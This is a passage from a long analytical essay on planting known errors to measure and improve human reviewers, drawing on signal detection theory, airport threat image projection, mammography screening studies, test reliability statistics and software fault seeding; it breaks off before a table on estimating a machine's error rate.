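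The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six readers found 7, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. False rejections, here meaning recalls of healthy women for further tests, were less common in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Reading session, 50% cancers |
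|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (h) | 70% | 88% |
| False rejection rate (f) | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows are calculated from the formulas for d′ and c. The criterion fell by 0.44, which means the readers went from slightly reluctant to slightly eager to reject, as the laboratory work predicts. But d′ also rose, so the shift in criterion alone doesn't explain the result. If d′ had stayed at its clinic value while the false rejection rate rose from 20% to 27%, the readers would have missed about 23% of the cancers instead of 12%.

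The rise in d′ is less certain than the fall in c. The clinic figures come from a single reading of each case, which gives d′ a standard error of nearly 0.3, and the gap between the two settings is only 0.4. The corrected measure from baggage screening, d_a, widens the gap (1.2 against 1.9), but there is no particular reason to think the correction fits mammograms.

If the rise is real, rarity may not be the cause, because the clinic and the session differed in other ways. The clinic figure combines fourteen radiologists, while the session figure comes from six of them who volunteered. Radiologists in a clinic may be tired or have other work waiting. Recalling a healthy woman frightens her and takes up a colleague's time, whereas a false rejection in the session had no consequences. That difference alone would make a sensible radiologist quicker to object in the session.

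Evans and colleagues reply that any rival explanation has to account for radiologists missing more cancers when they believe the patients are real, and that motivation should lead them to miss fewer. This is a fair answer to the idea that the clinic readers didn't care, but it doesn't address fatigue or the consequences of false rejections.

The researchers had no practical way to run a cleaner experiment. Raising the share of cancers in a clinic to 50%, or even 10%, would have alerted everyone. Showing a reader 50 cancers at 1% prevalence in a laboratory would take 5,000 mammograms, or about 150 hours at the session's pace. The researchers suggest planting cases among women whom a first reading has already flagged, where cancer is much more common, and comparing the two stages.

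The study tripled the share of cancers in the radiologists' work, and they still missed 30% of the planted ones. Planting a few items can measure reviewers' catch rate without changing it much, so it is good for testing but probably useless as a remedy, because changing how people search takes far more planted items.

### The price of a more willing reviewer

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and a criterion of 1.0 checks 100,000 decisions, 1% of them bad. The reviewer catches 599 of the 1,000 bad decisions and wrongly rejects 1,210 good ones. If a large number of planted errors lowers the criterion to 0.5 without changing d′, the reviewer catches 773 bad decisions and wrongly rejects 3,966 good ones. That is about 16 more false rejections for each additional bad decision caught.

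The number of false rejections for each additional catch depends heavily on how common bad decisions are. If 10% of the decisions were bad, the same change of criterion would produce fewer than two, because there would be more errors to find and fewer good decisions to reject by mistake.

Signal detection theory gives the criterion that makes the total cost of mistakes as small as possible:

c = ln[(1 − p)/(k·p)] / d′

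Here p is the share of decisions that are bad, and k is the number of false rejections that do as much harm as one miss. For the reviewer above, with k at 1, the best criterion is 1.8. At that criterion, the reviewer would catch only 28% of the bad decisions but would make 822 mistakes in total, compared with 1,611 at a criterion of 1.0. So a reviewer who has learned that errors are rare, and who minds every mistake equally, has good reason to let most errors through. Evans and colleagues likewise call the response to rarity "probably adaptive" in most natural situations.

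An organisation that wants the criterion at 0.5 is in effect treating one miss as being as bad as 28 false rejections. That trade is worthwhile when the miss is a bomb in a suitcase, since a false rejection takes only a few minutes' search by hand. It is much less obviously worthwhile for a breast-screening service that recalls healthy women. An organisation may therefore want a lower criterion, but it should choose one deliberately. A rise in the catch rate after planting begins does not prove that reviewers have become more attentive, because a lower criterion also raises the catch rate.

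### Artificial signals and bursts of targets

In an experiment published in 1964, R. T. Wilkinson tested whether artificial signals help people find real ones. During an hour of inspection with 8 real signals, people found 40% of them. When Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals and gave feedback, detection of the real ones rose to 90%. Without feedback, the same 40 artificial signals raised it only to 47%, so making signals six times as common did very little by itself.

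Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly, but only one of the seven improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and the searcher got feedback. *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search*, a conference abstract from the same group, describes the aim as getting people to keep the criterion that suits common targets while they search for rare ones.

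In Chen and Howe's experiment, volunteers practiced on 300 images, half of them with a weapon, then judged 1,000 baggage images without feedback, 2% of them with a weapon. Ten times during the task, they judged a block of 40 images, half with a weapon, and received feedback on each. With these blocks, their miss rate when weapons were rare was no higher than when weapons were common. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the blocks had shifted only their criterion for reporting a weapon.

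Two later studies used the same method on professionals. Evans and colleagues tested specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained US airport screeners (2013). In both groups, the bursts made people more willing to report a target, including during the rare-target stretch that followed, and this time d′ rose too. Chen and Howe argue that bursts can restore sensitivity only where rarity had lowered it. The new screeners may also have learned from the feedback what a weapon looks like inside a bag, which would have little to do with prevalence.

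The effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images. Wolfe calls a burst a "booster shot" and suggested that a radiologist might warm up with one before a day's screening. In the 2007 experiment, however, the bursts added 400 images to 1,000, so searchers had to view 40% more images to maintain the effect.

### What feedback teaches

Wilkinson's result suggests that planting works because of feedback. Newer research on the prevalence effect seems at first to contradict this. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, low prevalence raised the criterion only when people got feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and broaden their definition of a category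 as its members become scarce.

The two findings fit together if feedback teaches people how common targets are. In an ordinary stream, nearly every message reads "correct, nothing there", so feedback on every image reinforces the impression that there is nothing to find. In the bursts, half of the messages concerned an image with a weapon, and people got no other feedback, so they judged how common weapons were from the bursts. Caruso and colleagues interpret the burst experiments this way. The effect of feedback therefore depends on which cases it covers, and an organisation that gives feedback only on planted errors makes errors seem more common than they are, which is what it wants.

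TIP at European airports does this imperfectly, because screeners also get a message when they flag a bag without a projected threat. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags had projected threats. At that rate, a screener who flags more than about 3% of ordinary bags gets more messages about those bags than about projected threats, and may learn mainly that alarms tend to be wrong. A screener who rarely flags ordinary bags gets messages almost entirely about projected threats.

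False feedback can also shift the criterion. In experiments by Schwark and colleagues (2012), people were told that they had missed targets when there had been none, and they then found more of the rare ones. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammogram search, and their volunteers became so eager to report tumours that the usual effect reversed. An employer couldn't do this for long without losing the reviewers' trust. Planted errors are a more honest way to shift the criterion, since the misses that the reviewer hears about did happen.

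Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planting with and without feedback. Student volunteers looked for a T among Ls, or for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In the first of four experiments, 10% of 250 displays held a target, and the researchers added 50 planted displays with feedback, either in one block or scattered among the others. Scattering them raised detection of the ordinary targets as much as putting them in a block did. This result is useful because scattered items interrupt the work less and show how a person's performance changes during the day.

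In the fourth experiment, 81 students looked for both letters, and 80% of the planted displays contained the same letter. Planting raised detection of that letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain did not clearly depend on feedback. Students who got feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), which is part of why Becker and colleagues recommend it. But their advantage was not reliably different in the block without planted displays, where nobody got feedback. Some of the advantage may have carried over between blocks, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

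Becker's students gained about 8 points from planted letters without feedback, close to the 7 points in Wilkinson's experiment, but feedback added far more in Wilkinson's. A likely reason is that Wilkinson's participants inspected for an hour, while Becker's students needed about three seconds per display and finished a block in about ten minutes, too soon for most people to get bored. Feedback may do little to correct people's impression of how rare targets are but a great deal to keep them interested. Reviewers who work whole shifts are closer to Wilkinson's case.

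### Planted targets in place of a second reader

Planted items take up reviewers' time that an organisation could use in other ways. In breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe tested whether one reader would be enough if the time saved was spent on planted tumours.

The participants were volunteers, mostly undergraduates, who searched images of random noise for a target. In the first experiment the target was a faint letter T. In the second it was a pale disc with a blurred edge, representing a malignant tumour, and discs with sharp edges represented harmless lumps. Under double reading, 4% of the images held a target. In the planted version, each reader saw half as many ordinary images, plus about five planted images for every seven ordinary ones. Every planted image held a target, which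 raised the share of images with targets to 44%. The researchers told the readers about the planted images beforehand, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists about them, and gave feedback only on those images.

With the letters, the planted version probably increased both catches and false alarms. Chen and Howe put the odds that it had raised d′ at about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence. With the blurred discs, catches rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and d′ did not improve. The odds that readers had become more willing to answer "present" were about 11 to 1 in both experiments. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

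That seems right for the scheme they tested, but it doesn't show that planting does nothing. They compared planting with a second reader, so a tie means that planted targets helped roughly as much as another person did. The two schemes also had different rules for the final decision. Under double reading, an image counted as positive if both readers flagged it, or if one did and the reviewer agreed. With planting, one reader had to flag it and either of two reviewers could confirm it. Having two chances of confirmation makes a "present" verdict more likely, whatever planting does to the readers. In the letter experiment, the readers with planted targets also took 23 seconds to clear an image instead of 14, so the workloads were no longer equal.

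The students had no training in mammography. Chen and Howe respond that the students' false alarm rates were no worse than those of radiologists, which were about 20% in the Boston clinic, so there is no reason to expect more from professionals. This argument is weak, because people with very different skills can have similar false alarm rates on very different tasks.

### Reviewers find more of what is planted

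In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, students looked for two letters, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the planted displays. The more often a letter appeared there, the more students improved at finding it in the ordinary displays. They did not improve at finding a letter that never appeared in a planted display.

The third experiment tracked the students' eyes to find out why. Planting cut the share of targets that students missed without looking at them from 17.8% to 12.5%. It made no reliable difference to the share they looked at but failed to recognise. The students looked at about the same number of items before they gave up, so they were not searching more thoroughly. They looked first at items that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often.

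Wolfe's group had seen something similar in 2007. Chen and Howe report that when people searched for "any tool", seeing one kind of tool often helped them find a rare one. A water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help people detect a gun that appeared in 1%.

This limits the use of planted items both as a remedy and as a measure. They help reviewers catch the kinds of error that the organisation thought of planting, but may draw attention away from other kinds. They also overstate the catch rate for those other kinds, because reviewers have practised looking for the planted ones.

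Becker and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to real work. The letters T and O share no features, whereas guns and bombs are both weapons, and people can search by category. Planting a variety of weapons might therefore make screeners better at finding weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this with realistic images.

Their result also seems to disagree with Chen and Howe's. In one laboratory, planting items directed people's eyes, and false alarms stayed under about 2%. In the other, it made people say "present" more often, both rightly and wrongly. Part of the disagreement may be only apparent. When false alarms are that rare, a change of criterion big enough to explain the students' extra catches would raise the false alarm rate only from about 1% to 1.5%, which a small experiment could miss. But a change of criterion doesn't easily explain the eye movements.

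A better explanation is that the targets differed. A T is easy to tell from an L when viewed directly, so a miss usually means that the person never looked, and planting helps by showing people where to look. A blurred disc in noise remains doubtful however long someone stares at it, so a miss is mostly a matter of judgement, and planting changes how the person settles doubtful cases. Chen and Howe's results fit this explanation, since sensitivity showed at least a hint of improvement with the clearer letters and none with the discs. If this is right, planting should help most with errors that are obvious once noticed, like the flagrant commands that Anthropic's testers approved, and for subtle errors it should mainly raise the number of objections.

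### How much planting working reviewers get

Experiments that changed people's behaviour used far more planted items than any workplace does. The table compares these experiments with two real programmes, the Boston clinic and the European airport.

| Setting | Bad items without planting | Bad items with planting | Planted share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mammography clinic | 0.3% | 1% | 1.4% |
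| TIP at a European airport | almost none | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Planted letters scattered through a search | 10% | 25% | 17% |
| Bursts of common targets | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| Planted targets in place of a second reader | 4% | 44% | 42% |

Whether 2.9% is enough to make a difference depends on how the prevalence effect behaves at low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion grows roughly linearly with the gap in prevalence. If that holds, going from almost nothing to 3% would change very little, since 3% is still far from 50%. But they had little data below 1%.

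Mitroff and Biggs studied very rare targets with a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these items, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection seems to fall steeply when items are very rare. If the same is true at checkpoints, making a threat appear 1% or 2% of the time instead of almost never could help a great deal.

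The game measured how rare each individual item was, though, and the European airport spread its planting over about 250 objects. Any one of them appeared in roughly one bag in 8,600, which is rarer than the rarest items in the game. Improvised bombs together appeared in nearly 2% of bags. Whether TIP avoids the drop in detection may therefore depend on whether screeners perceive bombs as one kind of thing or as 150 different things. Varied libraries help stop screeners from memorising pictures, but they also make each item rarer.

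There is little field evidence on whether planted items keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that detection was higher at airports with TIP than at airports without it, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But an airport that adopts TIP also starts to monitor individual scores and retrain people who fall short, so the higher detection can't be attributed to the planted images alone. The airports that adopted TIP may also have been more careful to begin with. The 2025 and 2026 experiments by Kunar and colleagues and Becker and colleagues used simulated tasks, and there seems to be no recent trial in a working checkpoint or clinic.

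Such a trial would be feasible. An aviation authority could randomly assign different planting rates to checkpoints and compare them using covert tests, because the planted images are the treatment and cannot also measure its effect. Distinguishing a catch rate of 70% from one of 80% would take about 300 covert tests at each planting rate, a small part of what the Transportation Security Administration already runs in a year. The authority would also have to count the harmless bags officers opened at each planting rate to tell whether they had become better at spotting threats or only more suspicious.

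## How many planted items a fair score needs, and whether it predicts real catches

A reviewer who rejects 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, but a different 20 errors might easily have given 65% or 95%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate about 95 times in 100. Wilson's formula for it works well with small samples and with scores near 100%:

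[h + u²/2n ± u·√(h(1 − h)/n + u²/4n²)] / (1 + u²/n)

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 58% to 92%. If they catch 160 of 200, it runs from 74% to 85%. Planting ten times as many errors cuts the interval only to about a third of its width.

A reviewer's monthly score on 20 planted items mostly reflects luck. A screener who really catches 80% of planted images will score 70% or lower in about one month in five. If any such score requires retraining, the screener has a 93% chance of having to retrain at least once in a year. If fifty screeners all had a true rate of 80%, the best of them in a given month would typically score 95% or 100%, and the worst 55% or 60%.

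Airport screeners usually see more than 20 planted images. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener saw 345 in an average half-year, or about 58 a month. The average over all 728 screeners is lower, about 400 a year, because many worked there for only part of the four years. A monthly score of 46 out of 58, or 79%, has an interval from 67% to 88%, which covers most of the difference between good and poor screeners at that airport.

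A whole team's pooled score is much more precise than one person's. Fifty screeners together see about 2,900 planted images a month, so a team score of 80% is accurate to about 1.5 points either way. That margin applies only to those fifty people. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for screeners in general is about 2 points. That is good enough to tell whether a new scanner or shift pattern has made a noticeable difference, though little can be learned about any one member of the team from the same data.

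### Reliability

An interval describes a single score. To pick out the weakest screeners for retraining, a manager also needs to know how much of the difference between people's scores is real. The theory of psychological tests treats each person's observed score as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences:

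reliability = V_true / (V_true + V_error)

V_true is the variance of people's true scores and V_error is the variance of the measurement errors. With a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variance in scores is due to chance. According to the textbooks that Buser and colleagues cite, 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

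Longer tests are more reliable, because chance errors tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a similar test that is k times as long. Solving for k gives the length needed to reach a target:

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / [r₁(1 − r₂)]

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.7 times as many items, and going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.9 times as many.

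The formula might not have worked for TIP. It assumes that test items are interchangeable, but TIP puts a random threat into a random bag, and a screener's skill may change over six months. Buser and colleagues checked it on their 1.2 million planted images, which screeners saw between July 2015 and June 2019. They sorted each screener's images by time, paired neighbouring ones and randomly split each pair between two groups. Then they calculated every screener's catch rate in each group and correlated the two sets. If scores were pure luck, this correlation would be about zero. They repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the results. As they increased the groups from 5 images to 50, the reliability rose as the formula predicted.

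They could then calculate how many planted images a screener must see in a half-year for a fair score. The table also shows what share of screeners saw fewer.

| Half-year | Images for 0.7 | Images for 0.8 | Images for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 (16% saw fewer) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Fifth | 112 (16%) | 191 (21%) | 429 (50%) |
| Eighth | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| **Average of all eight** | **125** | **214** | **481** |

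An airport that scores people every half-year usually has enough data to compare groups of screeners, but often not enough to decide which individuals need retraining. By the last half-year, four out of five screeners had seen too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8.

### Why high scores need more items

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189, while the average score rose. The average was below 90% for the first two and a half years and higher after that. When scores are high, they differ less between people, so it takes more images to tell people apart reliably.

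The error variance of a score on n images is about h(1 − h)/n, so the number of images needed for a reliability r is

n = [r / (1 − r)] · h(1 − h) / V_true

When the average catch rate rises from 80% to 90%, h(1 − h) falls from 0.16 to 0.09, which alone would reduce the number of planted items needed. But V_true, the variance of screeners' true catch rates, fell faster. If the average score was a little under 90% in the first half-year and a little over it in the last, the figures of 93 and 189 imply that the standard deviation of those rates shrank from about 5 points to about 3.

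Reliability therefore fell even though each score became more accurate. Low reliability alone does not mean that a test is bad or the workforce is weak. If nearly every screener really catches between 87% and 95% of the planted images, ranking them is hard, but there is also less reason to rank them.

Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores rose because screeners had improved or because they had learned to recognize the pictures. They advise replacing the easiest threats when the average score approaches 90%. Replacing them makes it easier to rank screeners but harder to track the workforce's skill over time, because the average may stay flat while screeners improve.

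The same ceiling probably explains an older, more discouraging result. Hofer and Schwaninger correlated each screener's TIP scores on even and odd days. For cabin baggage, the correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. The cabin screeners had practised on the same library for several weeks before the study. For checked baggage, with a harder library of whole-bag images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. These correlations understate the reliability of the full scores, because each half of the split contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, with k = 2, gives a reliability of about 0.5 for the seven-month cabin score and about 0.82 for the one-month checked-baggage score.

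The checked-baggage results also show why an airport can't simply collect data for longer. Over 16 months, scores from odd and even days correlated at 0.94, but scores from the first eight months and the next eight correlated at only 0.75, with about the same amount of data in each half. The likely reason is that some screeners got better or worse relative to their colleagues. A score averaged over a long period is accurate, but it may still be good for a screener who began to struggle last month. Planting more items each month would avoid this but would cause more interruptions.

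Software can at least avoid judging screeners on too little data. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Zurich research centre that supplies training and TIP libraries, describes a program that compares each screener's results with the airport's targets and marks those who fall short as "Failed". If the airport sets a minimum number of images, screeners who have seen fewer are marked "Re-evaluation" instead. This safeguard depends on the minimum the airport chooses, and a minimum of 20 would offer little protection against unreliable results.

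### Do TIP scores predict real catches?

A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fakes. A TIP score is valid to the extent that it measures the ability to find real threats, and the closest available check is a covert test with a real prohibited item.

The European airport ran such tests regularly. Its quality-control team chose the items and where to hide them, and rated the difficulty of each test. Buser and colleagues used 1,184 tests in which the item was in a bag, so the X-ray screener had to find it. The tests covered 468 screeners, an average of about 2.5 tests per screener. Screeners passed 79% of the tests.

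The researchers compared each covert test result with the same screener's TIP score from the half-year before and after the test, controlling for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. If an average screener passes 79% of the time, a screener one standard deviation above average passes about 85%, and one a standard deviation below passes about 72%.

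The difficulty of the test mattered much more. The odds of passing the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds for the easiest, so a screener with a 90% chance on an easy test would have about a 52% chance on a hard one. Knives were harder to find than guns, while bombs were about as easy to find as guns.

This is the best evidence so far that TIP scores are related to how well screeners catch real threats, but it doesn't show that the scores measure skill. A screener who rejects a lot of bags will score well on TIP and also catch more real threats. Buser and colleagues could not rule this out, because the system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags rejected, and many of those bags did break the rules on liquids or electronics. An airport may not need to know why a screener finds bombs, but it should find out before presenting a high scorer as an example to colleagues.

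Another weakness is that the TIP scores include images from after each covert test, and the airport discussed the result with the screener. A failed test may have made the screener more careful and so raised the later TIP scores. This would make the link look weaker than it is, so it cannot explain why there was a link. Schwaninger, one of the researchers, chairs CASRA, which has a commercial interest in TIP, although the team declared no conflict of interest.

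Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, examined whether a modified mobile app could predict officers' job performance, and also compared TIP scores with covert tests. According to Buser and colleagues, they found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in a second, and concluded that the validity of TIP was unclear.

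A missing correlation is weak evidence against TIP, because covert tests are very noisy. Suppose screeners' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 7 points, and each screener takes two or three tests. Only about 7% of the variance in their results would come from true differences between screeners, and even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with those results at only about 0.26. A small study could easily miss a correlation of that size. The European data could show the link because they included over a thousand tests and, on average, about a thousand TIP images for each screener.

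### Why TIP scores run high

Even at the European airport, screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of covert items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to find 90% of real threats, because the real ones are harder to detect on average.

Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that artefacts from badly aligned threats raise the overall score by only about one point. Random placement may matter more, because the software sometimes puts a gun in a nearly empty bag, whereas a person trying to get one through will look for a better hiding place. Screeners may also have learned the pictures in the library.

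The gap is hard to interpret because the 79% pass rate depends on how many hard tests the airport chose to run. It would have been higher with only the easiest tests and much lower with only the hardest. Nobody knows how hard the next real bomb will be to see, so neither figure is the true catch rate. TIP scores are more useful for comparing groups, or the same group at different times, provided the library stays about equally hard.

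### Attention over a shift

Pooled TIP records can also show when in a session screeners miss things. This matters to European airports because EU rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes of doing something else. The limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, of the kind Mackworth began, rather than from research on baggage screening.

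Meuter and Lacherez (2016) examined TIP records from an international airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. At a slow pace, the catch rate did not change during the session. When screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, the rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of missed threats roughly doubled. Meuter and Lacherez had no false rejection rates, so it is unclear whether screeners got worse at seeing threats or only less willing to report them, as Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

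Buser's dissertation includes a laboratory experiment that separates the two. In two hour-long sessions, 71 professional screeners judged images, with threats in half the bags in one session and in one bag in eight in the other. Some had a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, while others worked straight through. Their sensitivity did not fall during the hour, with or without breaks. Their criterion shifted during the first 40 minutes, so that they rejected more bags when threats were common and fewer when threats were rare. Screeners without breaks reported more distress. CASRA cautions that the screeners knew they were being tested, which may have kept them attentive for longer.

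Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) then tested longer sessions in real work in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport could work sessions of up to 60 minutes in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, while 19 colleagues kept to about 20 minutes. The first group's sessions averaged 35 minutes. Both groups caught about 86% of planted threats.

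In the longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when images came at a fast pace, as 15% of them did. At every pace, screeners decided slightly faster as the session went on and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search, which suggests that they became less willing to reject bags, as in the laboratory. Differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in catch rates as time, pace and the other measured conditions combined.

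On this evidence, the researchers suggest considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. This seems reasonable, though the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. With about 20 screeners in each group and a standard deviation of 7 points among screeners, the true difference could be as large as 4 points in either direction. Screeners could also stop whenever they felt tired, so the data from the end of the long sessions came mostly from people who still felt fresh. An airport that imposed 40-minute sessions might get worse results.

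Breast screening shows a similar pattern without planted items, because follow-up eventually reveals which women had cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 specialists who set their own pace. The specialists found as many cancers late in a session as early, even after reading 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their time on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

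So the readers' criterion rose without a measurable drop in the number of cancers they detected. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, the same shift came with a small drop in detection. After the first hundred cases, readers detected about 5% fewer cancers and made 19% fewer false recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that Norwegian readers may recall fewer women to begin with, so that becoming more reluctant makes them miss some cancers.

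### Announced tests in breast screening

Follow-up takes years, so the UK's breast screening service also tests its readers directly, through a scheme called PERFORMS that has run for more than 30 years. Readers receive sets of 60 difficult cases, about a third of them with cancer, and know they are taking a test. Everyone reads the same cases, so, unlike in TIP, scores don't depend on which cases a reader happens to get. The organisers flag readers who score far below the rest so that they can get help or training.

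Researchers checked whether the scores reflect performance in the clinic by comparing the test results of 452 readers in England with their real screening results from 2013 to 2016. Each reader had taken at least five test sets and had been the first reader for at least 4,500 women.

| | Correlation between test and clinic |
|---|---|
| Cancers found, as a share of all cases read | 0.18 |
| Share of cases recalled | 0.15 |
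| Share of recalled cases that were cancer | 0.26 |

These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. The correlation for recall was the weakest, perhaps because recalling a woman in a test has no consequences for her.

Part of the weakness comes from the clinical figures, which are also noisy. A reader who sees 4,500 women finds only about 35 cancers. At that workload, chance alone would produce a standard deviation between readers of about 1.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual standard deviation across all 452 readers was 1.55. Much of the difference between readers in the clinic may therefore be luck, which no test could predict.

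The test was more useful for finding the weakest readers. The 56 readers whom PERFORMS had flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the clinic, compared with 7.9 for the others, and recalled about the same proportion of women. For a reader who sees 5,000 women a year, that is three or four fewer cancers found. About a fifth of the invited readers refused the use of their data, which may have skewed the comparison if poor readers were more likely to refuse.

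American results are less encouraging. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, gave 83 radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms and compared their scores with their clinical records. The test scores measured agreement with a panel of three experts about which women to recall. Across all the sets, the correlation between test and clinical performance was about 0.15 for both the catch rate and the share of women correctly cleared, low enough to be due to chance. It was higher, at 0.46 for the catch rate, in sets with only 15 cancers, many of them hard to see. In sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero.

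Hard cases should distinguish readers better than obvious ones, as they did in Hofer and Schwaninger's libraries. Why fewer cancers should help is less clear, and the result may be partly luck, because Miglioretti and colleagues looked at many combinations of sets and scores from so few cancers are imprecise. A radiologist who finds 12 of 15 cancers has a confidence interval from 55% to 93%. In one set with 30 cancers, the radiologists who did best on the test tended to have the lowest catch rates in the clinic, but that comparison included only 15 people.

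The American radiologists found between 72% and 83% of the cancers in the test, depending on the set, compared with an average of 87% in their own clinical work. The gap probably comes from the choice of cases, because the doctors who first read the same mammograms in the clinic, most of whom were not in the study, did about as well as the test-takers. As with the airport's covert tests, the score depends heavily on how hard the cases are.

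## Planted errors in software testing, audit and laboratories

An organisation can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed, which is often what it most wants to know. Programmers developed this method around 1970. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly adding bugs to a program and counting how many the programmer found. He took the idea from air defence, where a computer system showed radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance.

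In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM published a formula for the estimate, which Pfleeger (1998) explains in *Software Quality*. One member of the test team plants S faults in a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. They find s of the planted faults and n real ones. If they find the same share of both, s/S equals n/N, where N is the number of real faults the program had to begin with. So

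N = S·n/s

If the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, the program had about 40 real faults, and about 10 remain.

Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. By Wilson's formula, a score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from 53% to 89%. The program may therefore have had between 34 and 56 real faults, with between 4 and 26 still undetected.

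### When planted faults are easier to find

Mills's formula assumes that testers find planted and real faults equally easily. Suppose they find 30 real faults, which is 50% of the total, and 75% of the planted ones. The formula gives a total of 40 real faults, with 10 still to be found, but there are actually 60, with 30 still to be found. If the planted faults are harder to find than the real ones, the formula overestimates how many real faults remain.

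Pfleeger points out that the assumption is hard to meet because a team doesn't know a program's typical faults, and so can't copy them, until it finds them. The team can copy faults from similar past projects if it has any, but projects that look similar may differ in unexpected ways.

A rule for deciding when to stop testing relies on the same assumption. A team that believes a program has no faults can plant S faults and test until it has found them all. If it finds no real fault along the way, its confidence is S/(S + 1). Ten planted faults give 91%, and a contract requiring 98% would need 49. If the program had one real fault, as easy to find as the ten planted ones, the chance of its being the last of the eleven found would be one in eleven. Pfleeger calls the 91% the probability that the program has no faults, but that probability also depends on how likely faults were before the test,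 so it is lower for a program written in a hurry than for one written carefully.

Pfleeger also describes a method that needs no planted faults. Two teams test the same program separately. If one finds x faults, the other finds y, and q faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is x·y/q. In Pfleeger's example, the teams find 25 and 30 faults, with 15 in common. The first team finds half of the second team's faults, so it probably finds about half of all faults, which gives an estimated total of 50. Together the teams find 40, so an estimated 10 remain.

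This method underestimates the number of faults when some are easy for everyone to find and others hard for everyone. Suppose a program has 50 faults that each team finds 80% of the time and 50 that each finds 20% of the time. Each team finds about 50 faults, with 34 in common, so the estimated total is 74. Together the teams have found 66, so they conclude that about 8 remain, when the true number is 34. The same problem arises when an organisation has two people check the same decisions independently. The errors both miss are mostly the hard ones, and their lists contain little evidence of those.

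### Estimating a machine's missed errors

Mills's reasoning also works for a stream of machine decisions. The override rate, r, is a mixture of caught errors and false rejections, and solving its formula for the machine's error rate gives

p = (r − f)/(h − f)

If reviewers reject 1% of decisions, catch 60% of planted errors and wrongly reject 0.1% of good decisions, the error rate p is about 1.5%. Of every 10,000 decisions, about 150 are wrong. The reviewers reject 90 of those and approve the other 60. They also reject 10 good decisions.

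The answer changes a lot with h and f. In every row of this table the override rate is 1%:

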